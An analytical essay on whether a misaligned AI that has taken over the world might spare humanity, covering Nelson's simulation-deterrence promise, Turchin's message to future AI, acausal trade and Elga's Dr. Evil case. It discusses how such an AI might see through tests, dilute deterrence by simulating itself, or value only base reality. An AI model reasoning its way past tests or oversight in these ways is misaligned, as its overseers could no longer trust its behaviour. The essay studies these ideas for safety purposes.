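# Deterrence and acausal trade as reasons for a misaligned AI to spare its creators

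## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended and give little or no weight to human welfare. Some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would take control of the world and kill everyone while using the planet for its own ends. Since 2007, several writers have debated whether such an AI, after taking control, could still have selfish reasons to leave humanity alive. Their answers draw on decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, and on the philosophical question of whether one might be living in a computer simulation.

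The reasons discussed here are instrumental, meaning that sparing people would serve some other goal the AI already has. A landlord who cares only about rent has the same kind of reason to fix the boiler. An AI that cared about people would not need an instrumental reason to spare them, and alignment research tries to build AIs like that. The writers discussed here suppose that this attempt has failed. They imagine an AI that wants, for example, as many paperclips as possible, and ask whether it might get more of them by leaving the Earth alone.

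### Why ordinary deterrence fails after a takeover

Deterrence works when somebody holds back from an act because she expects another party to penalize her for it. For example, a driver can pay $15 to park, or park without paying and risk a $200 fine. If an inspector comes one day in ten, not paying costs her $20 a day on average (0.1 × $200), so she pays the $15. If the inspector comes one day in twenty, the average cost is $10, so she takes the risk. The two options cost the same on average when the chance of inspection is 7.5%.

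The driver is comparing expected utilities. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A and possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

An agent that maximises expected utility weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. An unlikely penalty can therefore deter it if the penalty is large compared with what the agent would lose by complying, but a penalty with zero probability can't, however large it is. After a successful takeover, no army, court or engineer could punish the AI, so on this simple accounting it has no reason to give up anything, however small, to keep people alive.

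Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, apply this reasoning to promises. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contends that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it", as worded in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). That claim is disputed, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the questions it depends on open. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of the book's online supplement, discusses a proposed solution. Under this proposal, humans who can still shut the AI down would let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, in return for a promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful.

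Yudkowsky and Soares think not, and they first argue against relying on honour. People keep promises partly because they dislike cheating. The standard explanation is that a good reputation helped our ancestors, who dealt with each other repeatedly, and that a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than an ability to tell when cheating would be advantageous. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters in training, would produce the same distaste.

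That leaves practical reasons, which Yudkowsky and Soares analyze using the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over many rounds cooperation can last, since a player who defects in one round can expect the other to defect in the next. But in a match of exactly ten rounds, defecting in the tenth is the better move because no round follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares see conquest as a last round of this kind. Their historical example is the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

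One reply is that the AI could bind itself in advance by making a commitment, which is a step taken now that makes its later action certain, or at least predictable to others. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* grants for the sake of argument that an AI could do this. Humans still could not tell a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI will want once it has matured. Also, if humans would have released the AI either way, the AI gains nothing by keeping its word.

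Yudkowsky and Soares believe promises can hold between minds that can inspect each other. MIRI researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other cooperates with it, and they proved that any two FairBots cooperate even when their source code differs. Humans can't read an AI in this way, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would not give up resources to keep a promise to humans, "even in small quantities".

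### Who might stand in for the missing retaliator

Even if nobody in the conquered world can reward or punish the AI, somebody outside it might. One candidate is a simulator, someone who runs a simulated world and can reward or switch off the agents in it. The AI's victory might be a test staged inside a computer, and an AI that can't rule this out may have something to lose by killing everyone. Rolf Nelson proposed a deterrent of this kind in 2007.

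Human survivors elsewhere are another candidate. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits into branches that are all equally real. In some branches, people may have succeeded in building an AI that does what they want, and they could use part of their wealth to reward misaligned AIs in other branches for sparing humans. Other writers suggest that powerful agents elsewhere, such as distant civilisations or the AIs they built, might judge an AI by how it treated its makers when it was free to do anything. These agents need not have any link to humans.

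These arguments all depend on what the AI believes about parties it has never met. To follow them, the reader needs some understanding of how an agent can be unsure where it is and how it should choose when other agents are predicting its choice.

### Not knowing which one you are

Someone can know a great deal about the world without knowing their own place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he can't learn from either book that he is Lingens or that this is the building he is standing in. This kind of ignorance is called self-locating uncertainty, and an agent has it when it doesn't know which of several agents with the same evidence it is. If someone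 runs nine exact digital copies of a mind, each in surroundings that look just like the original's, all ten have the same memories and see the same things. Each might reasonably give itself a one-in-ten chance of being the original, though the even split is a further assumption. From here on, "young AI" means an AI that is able to take over the world but not yet advanced enough to work out whether its world is simulated. Such an AI could be in the position of any of the ten.

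Nick Bostrom applied this kind of counting to human beings in his 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?". Suppose that advanced civilisations can run enormous numbers of ancestor-simulations, detailed re-creations of people like their own forebears, using a tiny fraction of their computing resources, and that they do so. Simulated minds would then far outnumber unsimulated ones. LessWrong's *simulation argument* gives the example of 1,000 complete simulations of our civilisation, which would contain a thousand simulated minds for each unsimulated one. If people can't tell which kind they are, each should put the chance of being simulated at 1,000 in 1,001, or about 99.9%. The argument is conditional, so it does not by itself show that anyone lives in a simulation. A person can still believe she is in base reality, the world that is not running inside a simulation, if she thinks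 that civilisations almost never become that advanced, or that those that do almost never run such simulations.

### Three rules for choosing

When someone predicts an agent's choice and acts on the prediction, decision theorists disagree about what "if the agent chooses this" should mean in the expected-utility formula. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

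| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a 99% accuracy record. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for, so the "if" in "if I take one box" means ordinary conditional probability. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, and its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box.

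Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses an act by what it causes. The agent's choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. If the chance that the box is full is p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The causal agent therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of the theory answer that the problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can accept that before the prediction it is wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that the rational act is to take both boxes once their contents are fixed.

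Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer to the situation of an AI that has already won. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal agent won't pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent won't pay either. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that she can already see she is in the city, so paying would give her no further evidence that she got there. Neither agent can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves both in the desert.

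An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays the driver. Wei Dai first set out this theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It tells an agent to follow the policy that would have been best to adopt before learning its situation. A policy is a full plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. According to LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, the agent ranks policies by its prior beliefs, those it held before making the observations. Suppose the hitchhiker promises to pay whether or not she will, and the driver misjudges her one time in a hundred. A policy of paying then has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while a policy of not paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The updateless agent follows the cheaper policy even in the city, where the payment itself gets her nothing.

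In counterfactual mugging, the first problem to which Dai applies the rule, the agent pays even in a world where she never receives any benefit. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. When the coin lands heads, causal and evidential agents keep their money, though both would have agreed to the arrangement if asked before the toss. At that point, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent hands over the $100 even though she knows the coin landed heads.

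Functional decision theory, described in the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, is closely related. Its followers treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that a good predictor also computes, and they too pay the driver. These newer theories remain contested. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of that paper, rejects the inference that choosing this way is rational because agents who do so end up richer.

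### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, each doing its part because it predicts that the other will. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls it a "speculative form of cooperation". Alignment Forum's *acausal trade* gives the example of two agents, one that values time most and one that values space most. Either may find itself in surroundings rich in the resource it values less.

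As an example with invented numbers, suppose the time-lover is in a universe with plenty of space, and what it controls there is worth 1 unit to itself but 10 to the space-lover. The space-lover is in another universe with the situation reversed. Each gets 1 if both serve themselves, and 10 if both serve each other. They can't communicate, so neither can propose the swap, check that it happened or retaliate if it didn't. But if each can work out how the other reasons, and gives only if it predicts that the other gives, then keeping everything yields 1 unit and giving yields 10. If the time-lover thinks the chance that such a partner exists is q, giving has an expected value of 10q, so it is the better choice whenever q is above one in ten.

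One side could cheat at the last moment, but a good enough predictor would foresee that too and withhold its half of the trade. The trade therefore needs agents that can predict each other, and the weaker one must offer something the stronger one values enough to take part. Each must also care about what happens in places it can never visit.

An agent that follows causal decision theory will not trade in this way, since nothing it does in one universe causes anything in the other. It could still respond to a simulator, because if its world is a simulation, its actions there cause the simulator to reward it or switch it off. For this, it only has to be unsure whether its world is a simulation.

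## Rolf Nelson's deterrence argument of 2007

Rolf Nelson proposed to create that uncertainty deliberately. In 2007 he posted a plan for deterring a future misaligned AI to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI. Matolcsi, who wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), knew of no earlier statement of the idea. Bostrom later wrote about the same idea, using the term anthropic capture for influencing an AI through its belief that it may be in a simulation. Nelson kept working on the plan on his blog, where his *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists eleven ways it could fail.

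### The two promises

Nelson simplified the future to two possibilities. In one, humans build a strong "friendly AI" in 2040, meaning an AI that works for human good, and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a "rogue AI", his term for a misaligned one. Its goal is to work out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet, invented self-replicating nanobots, and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson assumed that nothing anyone does before 2040 can make the good future more likely. He then asked whether someone alive in 2007 could still give the misaligned AI a reason to stop.

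His answer was to promise publicly that, if the future went well, he would ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the misaligned AI that might have existed. He would do this around 2050, once things had settled down. The copy would have the beliefs, goals and observations that the original would have had in 2040, so neither could be sure whether it was the original or the copy. The friendly AI would run the copy up to the moment when it was about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If the copy chose to do so, Nelson would shut it down, and it would never finish C. If it rewrote its own code to become friendly and worked out C in some harmless way, he would let it finish.

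A misaligned AI that had read the internet would know about this promise. It would have to consider that the year might really be 2050 and that its nanobots might be part of a test. If it is the original, there is no friendly AI, and nobody will carry out the promise. People only have to keep the promise in the future where things went well, when they no longer need its protection.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) retells Nelson's plan but includes only the threat of being switched off. Nelson's message also promised that a copy that complied would get its answer. This reward matters because some agents may refuse on principle to give in to threats.

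Nelson allowed that his wording might not be the best. Both AIs would be far smarter than he was, so he made a second promise that relied on their reasoning. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise, of all those he could have made in 2007, would have done most to entice a misaligned AI to become friendly, and he would then act as though he had made it. A misaligned AI in 2040 could consider the same question. If it reached the same answer, it could treat that promise as being in force even though no human had ever written it down. Nelson saw some danger that the friendly AI would secretly refuse to cooperate, and he promised to keep that danger as small as he could.

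In November 2007 he developed this on his blog into a more exact scheme called "the Open Promise". After advanced AI arrived, humans would ask an AI to search a set of candidate promises. Keeping a candidate promise had to require no advance preparation and no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's resources. Publicly committing to it also had to raise humanity's expected utility by a factor of at least 0.00001. Nelson's example was a promise that cut the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%. Such a promise would need to save humanity in only one in 100,000 of the futures in which it would otherwise die.

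If no promise qualified, nobody would owe anything. If several did, the AI would pick one of the best, giving more weight to the benefit than to the saving in resources, and humans would carry it out. Nobody would have to do anything that the society of the time considered blatantly unethical, such as inflicting pain on simulated beings if that society forbade it.

### What the argument needs

For Nelson's original promise to deter a misaligned AI, six things have to hold:

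1. Humans might build a friendly AI.
2. The friendly AI could recreate the misaligned AI, together with the observations it would have had.
3. Humans and their friendly AI would keep the promise.
4. The misaligned AI cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy.
5. It matters to the misaligned AI whether a simulator switches it off.
6. Sparing people costs the misaligned AI little.

The AI acts on its beliefs, so a promise that humans would keep has no effect if the AI expects them to break it. Turchin thinks a misaligned AI might doubt that anyone would build a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model it, or that Nelson would have access to the friendly AI in 2050.

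Recreating the misaligned AI is hard because it never existed in the good future, so the friendly AI has no original to copy. It would have to work out which misaligned AIs humans might have built, and one whose goal is 400 digits of C is just one of a great many possibilities. Turchin's solution is to ask any future friendly AI to simulate the most probable young misaligned AIs, with billions of simulations for every plausible design. He expects that an AI with a galaxy's resources would need only a small share of them to do this.

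Turchin also drops the requirement that humans build the friendly AI themselves. A single friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the copies. This makes it easier to believe that somebody is running them, but it makes Nelson's promise much less relevant, because an AI in another galaxy has no obligation to honour it.

Opinions differ on whether the AI could tell a simulation from the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page of their book's supplement, that reality is too large and detailed for today's developers to fake. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations built with current technology, but not for those that a civilisation spread across galaxies could run. Nelson found a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. As Nelson reports in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil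 in a similar position should let himself be deterred, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with the conclusion.

How much an AI gives up by sparing people depends on what the simulator demands. Nelson wanted the AI to become friendly. That is a small sacrifice for an AI with a single finite calculation to do, provided it can finish without using up the Earth. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would have to give up nearly everything. Turchin asks the AI to use only one millionth of its resources to imitate a benevolent AI. If it controlled a galaxy, this would still leave humanity with the energy of 100,000 stars.

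Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the resources humans hold on the AI's home planet would be especially useful in the first phase of its expansion. If so, by sparing humans the AI would lose more than the planet's share of its eventual holdings, because a delay at the start could delay everything that follows.

### When restraint is the better bet

Let q be the chance that humans build a friendly AI, and suppose that it then runs n copies of the misaligned AI. With probability 1 − q, humans build the misaligned AI itself, and there is one original and no copies. On average, then, there are qn copies and 1 − q originals. An AI that could be any of them, and that gives each the same weight, should put its chance of being a copy at:

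P(simulated) = qn / (qn + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.1. With nine copies, qn is 0.9 and 1 − q is also 0.9, so the AI's chance of being a copy is 0.5. With 90 copies, the chance is 9/9.9, or about 0.91. The friendly AI can therefore make up for a low q by running more copies. If q were 0.01, 99 copies would bring the chance to 0.5. If q is zero, planning more copies doesn't help, because no friendly AI will exist to run them.

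However, the AI might not weight all the copies equally. It could reason that a future doesn't become more likely just because it contains more copies of the AI. Then its chance of being a copy stays at q, which is 0.1 here, however many copies the friendly AI runs. Nelson's message described a single copy, and with n = 1 both ways of counting give q. Turchin's billions of copies raise the AI's chance of being a copy only if it weights them all equally.

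To decide what to do, the AI also needs to know what is at stake. Let L be what a copy loses if the simulator switches it off, and c what the original loses by sparing people. Restraint is the better choice when:

P(simulated) × L > P(real) × c

An example with invented figures shows how this works for Nelson's calculating AI. Completing C has a value of 1. An original that destroys humanity is certain to finish, while one that spares people has a 99% chance, because they might interfere. A copy gets to finish if it spares people and gets nothing if it doesn't.

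| | If the AI is the original | If the AI is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy humanity | 1 | 0 |
| Spare humanity | 0.99 | 1 |

Here L is 1 and c is 0.01. If the AI thinks there is one chance in ten that it is a copy, the left side of the condition is 0.1 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so it spares people even though it thinks it is probably the original. If q is one in a thousand and there is only one copy, the left side falls to 0.001 and the right side is about 0.01, so the AI does not spare them. With a hundred copies, weighted equally, its chance of being a copy rises to about 9%, which is enough for it to spare people.

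Turchin estimates at least a 0.5 chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 0.1 chance that such a simulation is testing the AI's behaviour, and a 0.1 chance that such a test is mainly about violence towards its creators. The product is 0.005. He calculates that if benevolence takes less than a millionth of the AI's resources, the AI gains at least 5,000 times what it gives up. In the discussion of an earlier draft, *Message to any future AI* (2017), he held that a 1% chance of being in a simulation would be enough for the AI to spare humans, since their atoms and habitats are worth so little to it.

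The three probabilities are guesses, though a margin of 5,000 leaves a lot of room for error. A bigger problem for the calculation is that simulators may have other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their supplement that some alien might just as well be upset if the AI did not kill the humans, and they see no particular reason to expect simulators who favour kindness. Turchin answers that killing everyone is irreversible, so an AI that holds off can still change its mind. A public promise also helps a little here, because it is evidence that people like Nelson would reward restraint if they got the chance, and nobody who would reward a massacre has made a comparable promise.

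### Nelson's lists of failures

In December 2007 Nelson's blog listed six ways in which an AI could be "deterrence-proof". In four of them, the AI never gives proper weight to the chance that it is in a simulation. First, it might destroy the world before considering the question. Nelson later added that this could still be a partial win if the AI then changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in. Second, no AI with limited computing power can completely follow the ideal Bayesian rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and its departures from that rule might happen to make it reject the idea that it is in a simulation. Third, its creators, convinced that their own world is real, might program in an axiom that the AI's world is real too. Fourth, the AI might come from an evolutionary process in which acting as though one is not in a simulation proved useful enough to become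 fixed.

Nelson considered an AI that fails in any of these four ways irrational, in the sense that AIs in its situation would on average attain their goals better if they all accepted that they might be in a simulation. The figures used above support this. If ten of 100 futures each contain a friendly AI running nine copies, and the other 90 each contain an original, there are 90 copies and 90 originals. The success rate is 50% if they all destroy humanity, because only the originals finish C, and 99.5% if they all spare it.

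However, only the copies benefit from the second policy. The originals' success rate falls from 100% to 99%. An AI that evolved in base reality would descend from originals that had done well there, and how simulated copies fared would have made no difference to its ancestry. Evolution could therefore favour the habit that is a mistake when judged by Nelson's average.

Nelson's fifth case is an AI that uses something like evidential decision theory and decides to create many simulated copies of itself. His reasoning is presumably that these copies would face no punishment, and that choosing to make them would be evidence for the AI that it is one of them. Suppose q is 0.1, the friendly AI runs nine copies, and the original also decides to run nine. The AI's chance of being one of the copies that face punishment then falls from 0.5 to 0.9/9.9, or about 0.09.

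A commenter on Turchin's earlier draft suggested that a misaligned AI might simulate the friendly AI to make it unsure of its own position. Turchin replied that doing this to an AI the size of a galaxy would take the energy of a million galaxies, whereas preserving humanity would take about 100 billion tonnes of material. His essay adds that a young AI has far fewer resources than a mature friendly one. This argument is weak if the misaligned AI expects to own a galaxy later and could delay the simulation until then. His argument about motives is stronger. The misaligned AI would be trying to save a millionth of its resources, while the friendly AI would be trying to save human lives, its main concern, and would have reason to use far more resources. Turchin admits that misaligned AIs could torture humans to gain a bargaining advantage in such a contest.

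The last of the six cases is an AI whose goals protect it from the argument. Those goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson did not call such an AI irrational.

Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of success and that "we'd have to be pretty lucky to pull it off". But he didn't consider the chance negligible, and he thought the plan might be worth attempting with so much at stake. He described it as a possible last line of defence.

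Most of the 2007 list is about the AI. By 2012, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, Nelson had added several problems with the people making the promise. They may not bother to run the simulations after a good outcome, even if doing so takes few resources. The simulations may also take a prohibitive amount of resources, or carry a real risk that the misaligned AI escapes and causes a catastrophe. They may break a future society's ethical rules for creating intelligent beings. Perhaps no AI built by humans was ever likely to be friendly, in which case nobody would be there to keep the promise.

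He also worried that promises made today might have no effect on what people do later. People might lose the desire to follow through, or use vague wording to fulfill a promise in some trivial, convenient way. The Open Promise seems especially vulnerable to this, since nobody knows what it requires until the time comes to carry it out. Nelson also considered that a promise might have no effect because a friendly AI follows a decision theory that leads it to run the simulations anyway, even against the wishes of the people around it. This case is less worrying, since the deterrent would survive without the promise.

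The new list also gives more reasons the AI might ignore a genuine deterrent. Some designs may be unable to conceive of being in a simulation. Nelson's example is AIXItl, a theoretical model of a general-purpose agent, which he says cannot act constructively once it is aware of a computer at least as powerful as itself. Other simulation arguments might outweigh this one and make the AI's behaviour hard to predict. The AI might also regard the scheme as coercion and have a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. Finally, if the AI values every additional share of the cosmos equally, and even a tiny change in its plans carries some minimum loss or risk, humans may be unable to offer a large enough reward to make up for it.

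Nelson also writes that humans never change what they do because of simulation arguments, and that whatever explains this may hold for many other powerful intelligences, perhaps all. "Never" is too strong, but very few people who find Bostrom's argument convincing seem to live any differently. This may only be because they can't infer from the argument what a simulator would want, whereas Nelson's promise specifies what the AI would have to do.

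### An AI that cares only about base reality

Donald Hobson raised a different kind of objection in a comment on an early version of Turchin's essay, and Turchin quotes it. Suppose the AI values only what happens in the real world. If it is in a simulation, it cannot affect the real world, so nothing it does there matters to it. It will therefore act as if it were in the real world even if it suspects it isn't.

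This changes the right-hand column of the table above. A copy that spares humanity gets 0, the same as a copy that destroys it, because neither achieves anything in base reality. L is then zero, and so is the left side of the condition for restraint, whatever the chance of being a copy. Even if the AI is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, destroying humanity has the higher expected value, 0.001 × 1 against 0.001 × 0.99. Running more copies can't deter the AI, because its decision depends only on the case where it is the original.

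Nelson's sixth case already included an AI whose goals explicitly refer to things outside any simulation. Hobson's objection applies to more AIs, because the goal need not mention simulations. An AI that wants physical paperclips, and doesn't count simulated ones, will reason the same way.

The objection does not work against the AI in Nelson's own example, whose goal is to complete a calculation. A calculation carried out inside a simulation is still a real calculation, done on the simulator's hardware, so a copy that the friendly AI switches off loses what it wanted. An AI that wants to keep running is in a similar position, because the copy really would stop. So is an AI that wants to protect its own reward signal, if it cares about the signal it is receiving now, wherever the hardware is.

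An AI might also give simulated paperclips some value, but less than real ones. If it values each one at a fraction w of a real paperclip, L in the condition becomes w × L. With an even chance of being a copy, and a sacrifice one millionth the size of L, any w above a millionth is enough to make the AI show restraint. This assumes the simulator would let a compliant copy make as many simulated paperclips as the original could make real ones. That seems unlikely given the computing power required, so the AI might have much less to lose than the calculation suggests.

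Matolcsi proposes that the simulator reward compliant copies with planets in the real universe. A copy that cared only about real paperclips would then have something to lose by killing everyone, so Hobson's objection would no longer apply. Nelson's penalty would not deter such a copy, because he threatens only to switch it off.

Turchin has several replies, most of which involve observers in the real world. He suggests that the AI may itself be in the real world and that other advanced AIs may be watching it, whether alien or built by humans in secret or in another country. If they found out that it had turned on its creators, they might trust it less in future deals. He also argues that humanity may be living in something like a zoo inside an alien civilisation. A zoo is part of the real world, so an AI that cares only about the real world would still have to take its keepers into account.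 These replies do not rebut Hobson's point about simulations. They give the AI a different reason for restraint, but relying on it would require evidence that such observers exist and care what happens to humans.

Turchin also raises the possibility of a "host-less" simulation, which runs by the laws of nature with nobody operating it. Simulations would then be the only reality, so an AI that ignored them would be ignoring everything. This might persuade an AI not to dismiss its surroundings as unreal, but it gives the AI no reason to spare anyone, because without an operator nobody could switch the AI off.

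His most direct reply is that developers may test an advanced AI in a simulation before they release a copy of it into the real world. An AI that wants real paperclips has a strong reason to spare the simulated humans, because if it kills them, no copy of it will be released to make any. It also can't safely behave well once and then attack after its release, because it would face the same choice again, still not knowing whether it was in the real world or another test.

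This makes L large again, but it changes who runs the simulation. Nelson's friendly AI has no reason to release a misaligned AI into a world that has gone well. In Turchin's case, the AI's own developers run the simulation before any takeover, on whatever computers they have at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to recognize these as simulations.

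## Whether the AI would think it might be simulated

A deterrent that relies on simulators cannot work on an AI that is certain its world is real. Nelson assumed that neither the original misaligned AI nor its copy could tell which one it was. Adam Elga had defended a similar assumption in a 2004 paper about a human villain.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so he is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the steps of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows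 that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil might dismiss the message because he was sure who he was before it came, his station is still impregnable, and he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate in a laboratory. But Dup would reason the same way and be wrong. Elga therefore thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, because his plans are not worth the risk of torture.

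Dr. Evil can't use his childhood memories to work out whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because Dup has the same memories. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't tell from this whether it is one or two, because he would remember none at two either.

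Dr. Evil can still trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, though he can't be sure that he is the one who lived it. Elga gets this result by assuming that the Force can copy memories but can't invent them. A misaligned AI couldn't safely assume this about its simulators, who might have made up the whole history in its training data. They might also have invented Nelson's promise, which the AI reads on what appears to be the internet.

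Elga's general principle, which he calls Indifference, is that similar situations deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. He counts two situations as similar if they belong to the same possible world, differing at most in who the person is and what time it is, and if the person's experience would be the same in both. The principle needs the same-world condition because, without it, a reader would have to think it just as likely that she is a brain in a vat, in a world quite unlike this one, as that she is an ordinary person with a book.

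### The argument for equal credence

Elga argues for the principle with the case of Al, who goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him overnight. In the morning, he and the duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. Elga adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no influence on the duplication. He then makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

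1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he knew the odds before he slept and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he found out that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the duplication happens in the same way however the coin lands.
3. Suppose he found out that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. His credence in heads should again be 10%.

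The second and third claims can both be true only if "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are equally likely. Tails has a 90% chance, so each gets 45%. Under the second claim, "Al and heads" is one-ninth as likely as "Al and tails", or 5%. The remaining 5% goes to "duplicate and heads".

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% |

Each row adds up to 50%, so Al should think he is equally likely to be either man. Since the coin doesn't affect who he is, he should think the same if there is no coin.

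The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a version of the case in which only one of the two men wakes. On heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate in a coma. On tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. If he could trust his memories of being Al, he could conclude that the coin landed heads. But Al knew the night before that somebody would wake with those memories whichever way the coin fell. Elga concludes that waking gives him no evidence about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

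Elga is uncomfortable telling Dr. Evil to surrender because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. When he read the message, he should then have been confident that he was one of those brains, and should have refused to surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains that faced torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil with millions more of his own. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of "brain race". A misaligned AI could enter such a race by running simulations of itself.

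In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson doubted that Elga would follow his own advice. He guessed that if Elga were asked whether he would let himself be deterred in Dr. Evil's place, his honest answer would be "No", but admitted that nobody could test this guess.

### From Dr. Evil to Nelson's AI

Unlike Dr. Evil and Dup, Nelson's original and its copy exist in different possible worlds. The original exists only if humans fail to build a friendly AI, and the copy exists only if they succeed. Elga's principle therefore does not determine how an AI should divide its credence between being the original and being the copy.

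Elga accepts that someone can reasonably give very little credence to many sceptical hypotheses, such as the idea that nothing exists except one deluded brain in a vat, even though she can't rule them out. But if she is confident that her own world contains several people with experiences just like hers, she can't dismiss the possibility that she is one of the others in the same way. Elga's example, which he takes from the philosopher Hartry Field, is a maintenance man dusting brains in vats who notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains have experiences like his own, he should wonder whether he is one of them. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is.

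An AI could accept all of this and still think it unlikely that the year is 2050, that humans succeeded and that its takeover is a test. That idea has better support than the lone brain in a vat, because it follows from ordinary estimates of how likely people were to build a friendly AI and then keep a promise. But the AI has to get its probability from those estimates. Elga's principle doesn't settle whether a future is more likely because it contains more copies, and the two ways of counting copies in Nelson's plan differ on this question.

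The principle would apply if both futures actually happened. On the many-worlds interpretation, the branch where humans failed and the branch where they succeeded are parts of one reality. A large enough universe might also contain many civilisations like ours, only some of which build friendly AIs. The original and its copies would then exist in the same world, as Dr. Evil and Dup do.

### Weatherson's reply

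Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks that Elga's principle is too strong even in the case of Dr. Evil and Dup. He agrees that Dr. Evil should treat the two possibilities alike, but denies that this requires a credence of exactly one half in each.

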